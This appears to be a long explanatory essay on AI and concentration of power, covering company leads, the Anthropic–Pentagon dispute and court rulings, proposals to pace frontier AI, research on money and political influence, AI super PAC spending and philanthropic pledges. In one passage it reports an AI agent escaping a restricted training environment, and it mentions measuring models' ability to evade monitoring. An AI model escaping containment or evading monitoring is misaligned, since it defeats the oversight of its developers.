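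These are good reasons to doubt that any company has a dangerous lead today, but a company could still gain one later. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that a lead of a few months would mean much more if AI greatly accelerated AI research. Suppose one company's AI makes research twelve times as fast, and its nearest rival reaches that point three months later. By then the leader will have made three years' progress at the old pace. Cheap access to last year's models would be little help to anyone trying to resist the leader.

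Evidence from late 2026 shows that AI already does a good deal of AI research. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. In November, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI, which would surpass people in every field, could arrive as soon as 2027.

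If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, and a three-month lead would amount to about four months of ordinary progress. By the same calculation, a 50% share would double the speed and a 90% share would make research ten times as fast, so automating the last few kinds of human work would add the most speed. The calculation is rough, because AI may also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, and experiments still need time and expensive chips. The 26% figure is also Anthropic's own estimate, and the company used its own models to rate the work.

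GovAI thinks that copying AI researchers could add the equivalent of millions of people to a field that now has only thousands, and that this could speed up research enough to overcome these limits. If it does not, rivals will probably catch up. A decisive lead is more plausible than it was a year ago because AI now does a much larger share of the work, but no company has yet gained such a lead this way.

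### Whether institutions would adapt in time

A company that pulled ahead would still face its own government, which has an army and can seize computers or arrest executives. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) treats company leaders as a smaller danger than heads of government mainly for this reason. The essay gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, but only about 8% for routes that involve a company leader alone. The most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a leading company. These are one writer's estimates, based partly on gut feeling, and they assume that AI surpasses people this century and reliably does what its controllers want.

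A government can restrain a company only if it understands what the company has built. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the companies that make the new models hold most of the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses. Dario Amodei, who runs one of those companies, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. But seeing the danger does not put a chief executive under anyone's control, so outsiders still need ways to check on the company.

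There are grounds for hope. 80,000 Hours notes that almost everyone, including most powerful people, would lose if one small group took control, so they have good reason to stop it. Anyone attempting this may also hesitate to use AI that could turn against them. Handing decisions to AI does not in itself take away people's power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people may keep the right to make the final decision and the means to replace a system they dislike. For example, a city that lets AI run its buses can go back to human managers if it still has some or can train them.

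Closer government oversight would make it harder for a company to seize power, but it might make it easier for a president to do so. Cotra would instead require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would check both. Selling every internal model would reduce company leaders' advantage over everyone else, but it would also give more people access to AI that can help with cyberattacks or weapons.

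## The case for leaving AI with a few careful companies

Cotra's proposal to make companies sell every model they use internally would alarm anyone who thinks that some AI should not be widely available. People who would rather leave AI with a few leading companies can accept that concentrated control is dangerous and still argue that the alternatives are worse. They have three arguments. The first is that dangerous abilities should not spread to thousands of users. The second is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should build it first. The third is that private companies can refuse to help a government that wants to misuse AI.

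### Keeping dangerous abilities scarce

Governments try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading because every new owner adds a chance of theft, accident or war. In the non-proliferation argument, the same reasoning applies to AI that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Suppose each holder of such a system has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is about 0.5% with five holders and 63% with a thousand.

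Although 80,000 Hours treats extreme concentration of power as one of the world's most pressing problems, it accepts that catastrophic misuse would be much less likely if only one actor had dangerous AI. A sole developer would also have no competitor pushing it to skimp on safety. But 80,000 Hours also argues that wide access would help people defend themselves, and that a race to become the only holder might make rivals more reckless. The calculation above leaves out both effects. It also treats all disasters as equally bad, although a single holder whom nobody can resist could do more lasting harm than a criminal the police can catch.

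Anthropic followed the non-proliferation approach with its Mythos model. In April 2026, after briefing senior officials at several government agencies, it announced that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A limited release can give defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool. But the company decides who counts as a defender, and everyone else has to wait.

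Leading AI models, like nuclear weapons, are hard to make, but they are harder to keep scarce. Training one takes huge numbers of expensive chips, much as enriching uranium takes a large plant. Once trained, though, a model is a file that a thief can copy, and open-weight developers are only months behind. The comparison is therefore a much stronger case for giving defenders a head start than for a permanent monopoly.

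### Watching a few companies

Inspectors could regularly visit five companies but not five thousand. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

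For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR got an unusually close look at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders cannot check METR's reading.

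Close inspection is affordable when there are only a few companies, but they may still be unwilling to share what inspectors find, and a company that is further ahead has a better excuse for secrecy.

### Hoping that a careful developer leads

OpenAI's founders feared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human or greater ability, might escape human control. They thought a nonprofit would be the most trustworthy organisation to build it, in contrast to Google's for-profit laboratory, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). In its articles of incorporation, quoted by critics of its restructuring in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, OpenAI promised that AGI would benefit "all of humanity" rather than serve anyone's private gain. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that campaigning for safety was not enough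 and that it had to be at the cutting edge itself. It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead.

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, calls its strategy a "calculated bet" in its constitution for Claude. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

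The case for leaving AI with a few careful companies assumes that powerful AI would arrive about as fast without them, that being ahead lets them make the outcome safer, and that they will stay careful once they are ahead. The first assumption is doubtful for companies as successful as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI set out to be a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a safer alternative to it, but each new company gave the others another rival to keep up with.

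Leading the field helps with safety in some ways, because researchers can study the strongest models directly and lawmakers listen to the people who build them. But competition can weaken the caution that justified the strategy. When Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of highly capable AI, resigned in 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's leaders had come to believe that releasing AI widely was the safest course because people could find its flaws early. They may have sincerely changed their minds, but the new approach also benefited the company commercially.

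Any developer can call itself the careful one and define care to suit itself. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes the safer future as one in which power is "broadly distributed". In August 2026 Altman warned against leaving AI to a few powerful companies, although OpenAI is one of them. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* took his warning as a reference to Amodei.

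Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of how careful it is than its descriptions of itself. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment. Anthropic gave up military business rather than drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

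If AI takes over the work of officials like those who ignored Kapp's orders, the companies that supply it may be among the few who can still refuse such orders. Advanced AI may also be more dangerous in the hands of a government than in those of a company, because a government commands an army.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

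At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, writing that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces.

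That complaint has some force, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had suggested officials call them in real time for exceptions to the limits, but an army can't sensibly fight that way. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer, who supported the government in court, argues that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses.

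Anthropic answered that it was choosing what to sell, not giving anyone orders. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its terms, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

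### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, had not given it a fair hearing beforehand, and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger. A day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but ruled that it could not use the designation as a punishment.

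Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws. The law in the case before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the appeal covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one, so it is much easier to apply to an American supplier that builds limits into its product.

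In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A recent disagreement over a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions about AI regulation.

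The two courts treated similar incidents very differently. Lin found that Claude had refused one set of requests because a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the use of Claude in the operation.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

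Whatever the courts decide, the dispute gives only modest support to the idea that companies can check the state. Anthropic's refusal made the issue public and forced officials to defend themselves in court, but it did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the split.

A company can block a government's plans only if the government can't replace it. If the government can't, the company has a veto, and Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives would be much stronger. Anyone who welcomes Anthropic's refusal should also ask whether they would accept Musk having the same power over an army that depends on Starlink. Refusing to sell is easier to defend than having the power to cut off a customer who has come to depend on the product, and according to Lin's findings, Anthropic could only refuse to sell.

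### Whether rivals can hold back together

A few companies should find it easier to agree on restraint than many would. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

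They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

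Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on a proposal meant as a starting point, and OpenAI published years of its own scores, which companies rarely share.

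Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's scores too and offered to work on shared measures, but he named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it improves through feedback on tasks such as writing code.

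凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability and GPT-4o 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower on ability, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan's second worry is that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. His third is that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from people's intentions. He would also track a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

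Independent researchers Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raise a further problem in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They argue that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit barred them from using. A company that broke the agreement could then catch up with the old trend very quickly, and spies could steal the unused methods. The temptation to cheat would therefore grow the longer everyone else kept the agreement. They still think the limit would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance and competent auditors looked for cheating.

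This exchange is evidence that two fierce rivals can discuss restraint in public and share data, though not yet that they can practise restraint together. Neither post commits Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceX or any Chinese developer to anything. Amodei does not seem to want to rely on goodwill alone, since his latest essay on slowing AI development proposes legislation as well as voluntary steps, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

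### Who has the right to decide

Even companies that kept such an agreement would be choosing how fast everyone's world changes. Good intentions would make them better holders of power, but would not give them a mandate to hold it. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". But humanity as a whole cannot question a chief executive, overrule a decision or dismiss a board, so this kind of accountability constrains a company very little.

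OpenAI's leaders have accepted part of this objection. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes an earlier statement in which Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said they wanted the public to set the limits on superintelligent systems democratically. The 2026 proposal also leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but the companies decide by default until society has a way to do so.

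A government could take over the most advanced work itself, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Its leaders would then have a mandate, but they would control both the AI and the army, the combination that worries people who study AI-enabled coups. Public control might not remove private influence either. In the fictional scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile, the US government puts all American AI development under a council of nine. The leading company gets three seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers, and its executives eventually steer most of the decisions.

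An international laboratory could avoid dependence on one president. Some researchers have suggested a model like CERN, the European physics centre, where each member state has one vote. But a single laboratory would still be a monopoly, and governments that disagreed might be slow to act in an emergency. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) instead proposes dividing authority over AI among citizens, governments and companies so that each can check the others. The branches of government in Madison's design have legal powers to resist one another, but citizens now have few such powers over an AI company.

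## Whether money buys political results

Critics of large fortunes assume that an owner can turn money into political power. Democrats swept the 2026 elections despite Elon Musk's spending, which counts against that assumption. But a donor may want things other than an election win, such as blocking a law, getting a meeting with an official, or making legislators afraid to propose something. Of these, the evidence that money works is strongest for getting meetings and weakest for making legislators afraid.

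### Whose preferences become policy

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known test of who gets what they want from the American government. They used 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each question they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among affluent people at the 90th percentile. They also recorded which powerful interest groups were on each side. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

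Each of these measures predicts policy fairly well by itself. Bashir (2015) reprints the coefficients in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*. They show how strongly the chance of a policy change rises with support for it, and are 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups. But average and affluent citizens usually want the same things, so a politician who listened only to the affluent would seem to be serving everyone. Gilens and Page therefore put all three measures into one statistical model to estimate the effect of each while holding the others constant. The coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, close to zero, while those for the affluent and interest groups were still 0.76 and 0.56.

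In Gilens and Page's model, a policy change had about an 18% chance of happening if one in five affluent people favoured it, and a 45% chance if four in five did. The chance stayed at around 30% however many average citizens favoured the change. Several newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, although Gilens and Page did not call it one.

### Who wins when the groups disagree

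*When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) uses the same data and finds that most middle-income people and most affluent people were on the same side on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and middle-income people 87 times.

| Who wanted the change | Proposals | Adopted | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the middle, but not the affluent | 78 | 20 (26%) | 58 (74%) |
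| Most of the affluent, but not the middle | 107 | 40 (37%) | 67 (63%) |

The affluent won 98 of the 185 disputes and the middle won 87, a nearly equal split, and Branham and colleagues conclude that the affluent do not dominate. But the middle had an advantage. It opposed the change in 107 of the disputes, and two-thirds of all these proposals failed, so it would often have won even if the government had ignored it. If the government had ignored both groups and adopted 60 of the 185 proposals at random, the middle would have won about 98 disputes and the affluent about 87. The affluent therefore won only about eleven more disputes in 22 years than expected by chance, and the gap between the two adoption rates is only just statistically significant.

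Counting wins also gives a small change the same weight as a large one. Bashir points out that at least nine of the questions were about NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, and each counted as a separate win for the affluent. The affluent also won on issues other than taxes and trade, such as wider access to the abortion pill RU-486, which they favoured and most middle-income people opposed.

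Gilens distinguishes between influencing policy and merely agreeing with it, a point he repeats in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*. A subject who happens to share all the king's opinions gets every law he wants but has no power. This is a good reason not to measure influence by counting how often people get the policies they want, but it means that conclusions about influence depend on the statistical model.

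Bashir doubted that the model could separate the influence of two groups whose opinions are so similar. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had influence, with a coefficient of about 0.4, and the method still produced an estimate near zero in more than a fifth of trials. Gilens replied that Bashir had discarded about 95% of his artificial datasets and kept those in which average citizens happened to look weak. Without that filter and one other step, the misleading result appeared in fewer than 1% of trials. Gilens seems to have had the stronger argument.

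### Why the surveys cannot settle who has influence

A newer and more serious objection concerns how Gilens compared income groups in earlier work. He looked only at proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this can hide poorer people's real influence. The cause is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in each of two data sets disappears in the combined data.

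Suppose that politicians do respond to the poor, so that 30 points more support among the poor raises a proposal's chance of passing by 10 points:

- Among proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do, those with 20% support among the poor pass 30% of the time, and those with 50% support pass 40% of the time.
- Among proposals that the poor like more, those with 50% support among the poor pass 20% of the time, and those with 80% support pass 30% of the time.

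If we combine equal numbers of each, proposals pass 30% of the time whether 20%, 50% or 80% of the poor support them, which makes the poor seem to have no influence.

Gilens's real data show a similar pattern. Enns could correct for the paradox, but the corrected method gave much the same answer whether he built the artificial data so that both groups influenced policy or only one did. He concludes that the groups' opinions are too similar for these surveys to show whom politicians follow. The 2014 study used all 1,779 questions, so it avoids the paradox. But Enns finds that its result depends heavily on an estimate of how much survey error the income groups share, and he thinks this estimate is too high. When he treats the public as a single group, its opinion predicts policy at least as well as the positions of business groups do.

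The objection does not account for one gap in the example. A proposal with 50% support among the poor passes twice as often if the affluent like it more than the poor do. Gilens's data contain a similar gap, but Enns doubts that it helps the affluent, because it also applies to changes they strongly oppose. In 1986, for instance, only 17% of the affluent supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the health programme for older people, but that was more than the 6% of poor people who did. He suggests that billionaires or large companies may be the ones who want such changes.

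The statistician Andrew Gelman put questions to Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026) and was not persuaded that the political conclusion changes much. He thinks most people always understood "politicians listen to the rich" as a relative claim. Enns answered that many people take the claim of zero influence literally and that those who believe it have little reason to vote.

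None of this research is about billionaires. According to Enns, a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public-school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page expected the very rich to have more influence than that family, and Enns agrees, but their data don't include the preferences of the very rich. We therefore can't learn from the study or its critics what Musk or Sergey Brin gets for his money.

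### What donors get from Congress

It is hard to tell what donations do by comparing politicians who receive them with those who don't, because donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them and might have met with them anyway. A review of earlier research on campaign money found that more than three-quarters of it was inconclusive or went against the idea that money buys political results.

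In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) used an experiment to test whether donors get more access to Congress. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical, asked the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, to meet about a dozen of its supporters in each district. All the supporters had given money to political campaigns, but CREDO mentioned this only to some randomly chosen offices. When an office knew that the visitors were donors, senior policymakers made themselves available between three and four times as often.

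Shared opinions cannot explain this difference, because the offices that heard about the donations were chosen at random. The result is strong evidence that being a donor helps people get meetings. Some offices may have taken the mention of donations as a sign that CREDO cared more about the bill, but a group without donors could not have sent that signal. The experiment covered one bill and one party and did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

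The visitors were not famous or very rich. As Kalla and Broockman noted in a summary for the public, nobody mentioned a huge gift to a super PAC, so a billionaire would presumably find it even easier to get a meeting. Each meeting with a donor also leaves less time for everyone else, the crowding out that worried Rawls.

### How little campaigns change votes

Votes seem to be much harder to buy than meetings. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) combined the results of 40 field experiments on campaigning and added nine new ones. In both sets, the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

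One exception was Working America, a group linked to trade unions, which ran early experiments to find out which voters could be persuaded. In one state in the presidential race, concentrating on those voters gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls and intuition, according to a brief by Kalla and Broockman (2017). A rich campaign can afford this kind of research more easily than a poor one.

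The average effect of zero is for changing people's minds, but campaigns also spend money on getting their existing supporters to vote. The nine new experiments tested personal contact, not television advertising. In a general election, most people vote for their usual party regardless of campaign leaflets, but in a primary or a referendum they can't rely on party labels, so advertising may have more effect. Money can also matter before a campaign begins, if someone decides not to run because they cannot raise enough.

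### California's vote on taxing billionaires

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% wealth tax on Californians worth more than $1 billion, mostly to fund healthcare. Voters rejected it in November 2026 by 52.8% to 47.2%. *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (Hwang, 2026) reports that billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it and that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (ABC News, 2026) gives a lower figure of more than $333 million because it counts only what a single committee raised, with large gifts from Brin and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt.

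The healthcare union behind the tax expected it to raise $100 billion. If that was right, opponents spent less than 0.4% of the tax they faced, and the spending was worthwhile even if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by only half a percentage point. The amount they spent therefore does not show that anyone expected it to decide the result.

The spending may still have decided the result. The tax would have passed if about three in 100 voters had switched sides, and a campaign with ten times its opponents' budget could plausibly have moved that many. But California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, also opposed the tax, as did the state's largest teachers' union and other usual allies of the party. They argued that a single payment would not fix the state's finances, and other opponents warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax.

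In other votes that day, Californians agreed to extend a higher tax on incomes above $371,000. Voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners, after much cheaper campaigns. We would expect these results if money defeated Proposition 40, but also if voters like to tax high incomes and are wary of taxing assets, so they are only weak evidence that money decided the vote.

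Proposition 42, which the same committee supported, may matter for longer. It passed narrowly and bans the state from introducing taxes on people's financial assets. Legislators cannot override it, so the union, which hopes to try again in 2028, would have to persuade voters to lift the ban either before they approve a tax or at the same time. Donors who defeat a tax usually have to defeat it again the next time someone proposes it. Here they also helped make the next attempt harder, although they still needed a majority of voters to agree.

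### AI money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs tried to influence AI policy through the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections. Even with that condition, the donation can free up the nonprofit's other funds for elections.

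AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future alone seems to have spent more than that. It had raised $140 million by October, according to *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026), and it finished the campaign with just over $20 million. The $79 million must therefore leave out a good deal of spending, perhaps including state elections and running costs.

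Most of the Republicans the networks backed in close general elections lost. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In October, even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. However, Republicans in general had a bad year, and these candidates might have lost by more without the help.

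Shortly before election day, Sledge calculated that close general elections had received only 5% of the networks' direct spending, while primaries had received $50.7 million. Stan reported that most of the roughly $10 million Leading the Future spent on the general election went to safe seats. Money can hardly change who wins a safe seat, but it may earn the gratitude of someone about to enter Congress. If the donors want access, a safe seat is a better investment than a close race, and counting wins and losses will not show whether they got it.

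### Why Alex Bores's defeat proves little

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. In June 2026 he came second in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Together that is about $23 million, but Sledge's total from federal records is $21.3 million, so one figure probably includes spending that the other leaves out.

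This race doesn't prove that the AI industry can defeat its critics or that campaign spending is ineffective, because nobody knows how Bores would have done if both networks had stayed out. He lost even though the network supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the one opposing him. Each side's advertising may have cancelled out the other's, and the attacks may even have helped him by making him better known. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future may only have replaced one supporter of regulation with another.

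The race could still have frightened other legislators. Leading the Future resembles Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured rules it disliked and help friendly ones in both parties. A state legislator considering an AI bill may think more about the $8.1 million than about Lasher's opinions. This effect is the hardest to measure because no one records the bills that legislators decide not to write. A researcher could check whether legislators who plan to run for Congress became less willing than their colleagues to sponsor AI bills after June 2026, but one race is not enough to show that they did.

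The unpopularity of AI companies may ease the fear that their money buys political results. Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns against the industry's political spending, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC, Landymore reported. The result deserves some caution because it comes from a campaign group and super PACs are not allowed to donate to candidates.

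### What Musk got for his money

Landymore writes that Musk spent more than $445 million on Republicans before the 2026 midterms and nearly as much in the 2024 campaign. Federal filings for 2024 show less, about $290 million, most of it in support of Donald Trump. After Trump won, Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, a new body that cut federal staff and spending. There he helped dismantle USAID, the agency that ran much of America's foreign aid.

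Nobody can show that Musk's money won the election. Trump carried all seven main battleground states, and governing parties lost support in many other democracies that year. But Musk could benefit without having changed the result, as long as Trump was grateful to him or expected to need him again. Musk was also famous, owned a large social network and ran one of the government's main contractors, so he might have got a government job without donating. The case shows that a very large donor can gain public power without being elected, but not how much of that power the donations bought.

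Musk's power in government also depended on Trump. He left at the end of May 2025, and within days he and Trump were quarrelling in public and Trump was threatening the federal contracts of Musk's companies. Musk's departure did not undo the cuts he had made.

Elon Musk's spending has been less effective with voters. In April 2025 he and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on an election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, and their candidate lost by about ten points. In 2026 he spent more than in 2024, and the Republicans lost. They might have done worse without him, but these defeats are hard to reconcile with the idea that a billionaire can simply buy an election.

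### Lobbying to override state AI laws

Much of the AI industry wants one national framework instead of separate state laws. It argues that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Several large technology companies lobbied for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Republicans put the ban into a budget bill in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The industry was divided on the ban, which Amodei had publicly opposed.

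In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but this one gave AI companies some of what the Senate had refused them. The companies' leaders have had good access to Trump, which may have led him to sign it. He may also have signed it because he already agreed with them about China, and we cannot tell from the timing which reason mattered more.

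The Senate vote is good evidence that a rich industry can lose badly on something it wants, although overriding state laws is especially difficult. To prevent state regulation, the companies need Congress to pass a law, and most proposed changes fail whoever supports them. Blocking strict federal rules is much easier, because 41 of the 100 senators can usually stop a bill from reaching a final vote.

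## How much of the promised giving is binding

Defenders of AI fortunes can point to promised gifts far larger than anything the donors have spent on elections. The commitments connected with Anthropic are worth about $248 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, and the OpenAI Foundation held another $167 billion in shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025. Very little of this has reached charities that run their own programmes, such as food banks or research institutes. Some of it may never reach them because Anthropic's founders, for example, could legally change their minds.

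### How to read a pledge

A pledge can be anything from a finished transfer of shares to a sentence on a website. Five questions help to tell them apart:

- Whom does it bind? A company's promise does not commit its founders, and theirs does not commit the company.
- What is the legal instrument? A donor can rarely undo a completed gift, but can drop a statement of intent at any time.
- Who controls the money in the meantime?
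- When does the donor have to pay?
- Who can enforce it? American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a named charity, especially if the charity has already spent money because of it. A general promise to give to good causes names nobody who could sue.

| Commitment | Whom it binds | Instrument | Who controls the money now | Deadline | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | Shares placed in a company that Anthropic owns | Anthropic | None announced | No outside body announced |
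| Anthropic employee programme | Employees who have given shares; Anthropic for the match | Gifts of shares and a written plan | For shares in donor-advised funds, the sponsoring charity, on the donor's advice | None for donor-advised funds | The sponsoring charity, once it owns the shares |
| Anthropic founders' 80% pledge | Nobody, legally | Statement of intent | Each founder | None | Nobody |
| OpenAI Foundation's assets | The Foundation | Charity law and its stated mission | The Foundation's board | No minimum yearly payout | State attorneys general, if it misuses the assets |
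| Musk Foundation's assets | The foundation | Charity and tax law | Elon Musk and two other directors | About 5% of investment assets a year | The federal tax authority |
| The Giving Pledge | Nobody, legally | Public promise | Each signer | The signer's death | Nobody |

### Anthropic's fund, match and founders' pledge

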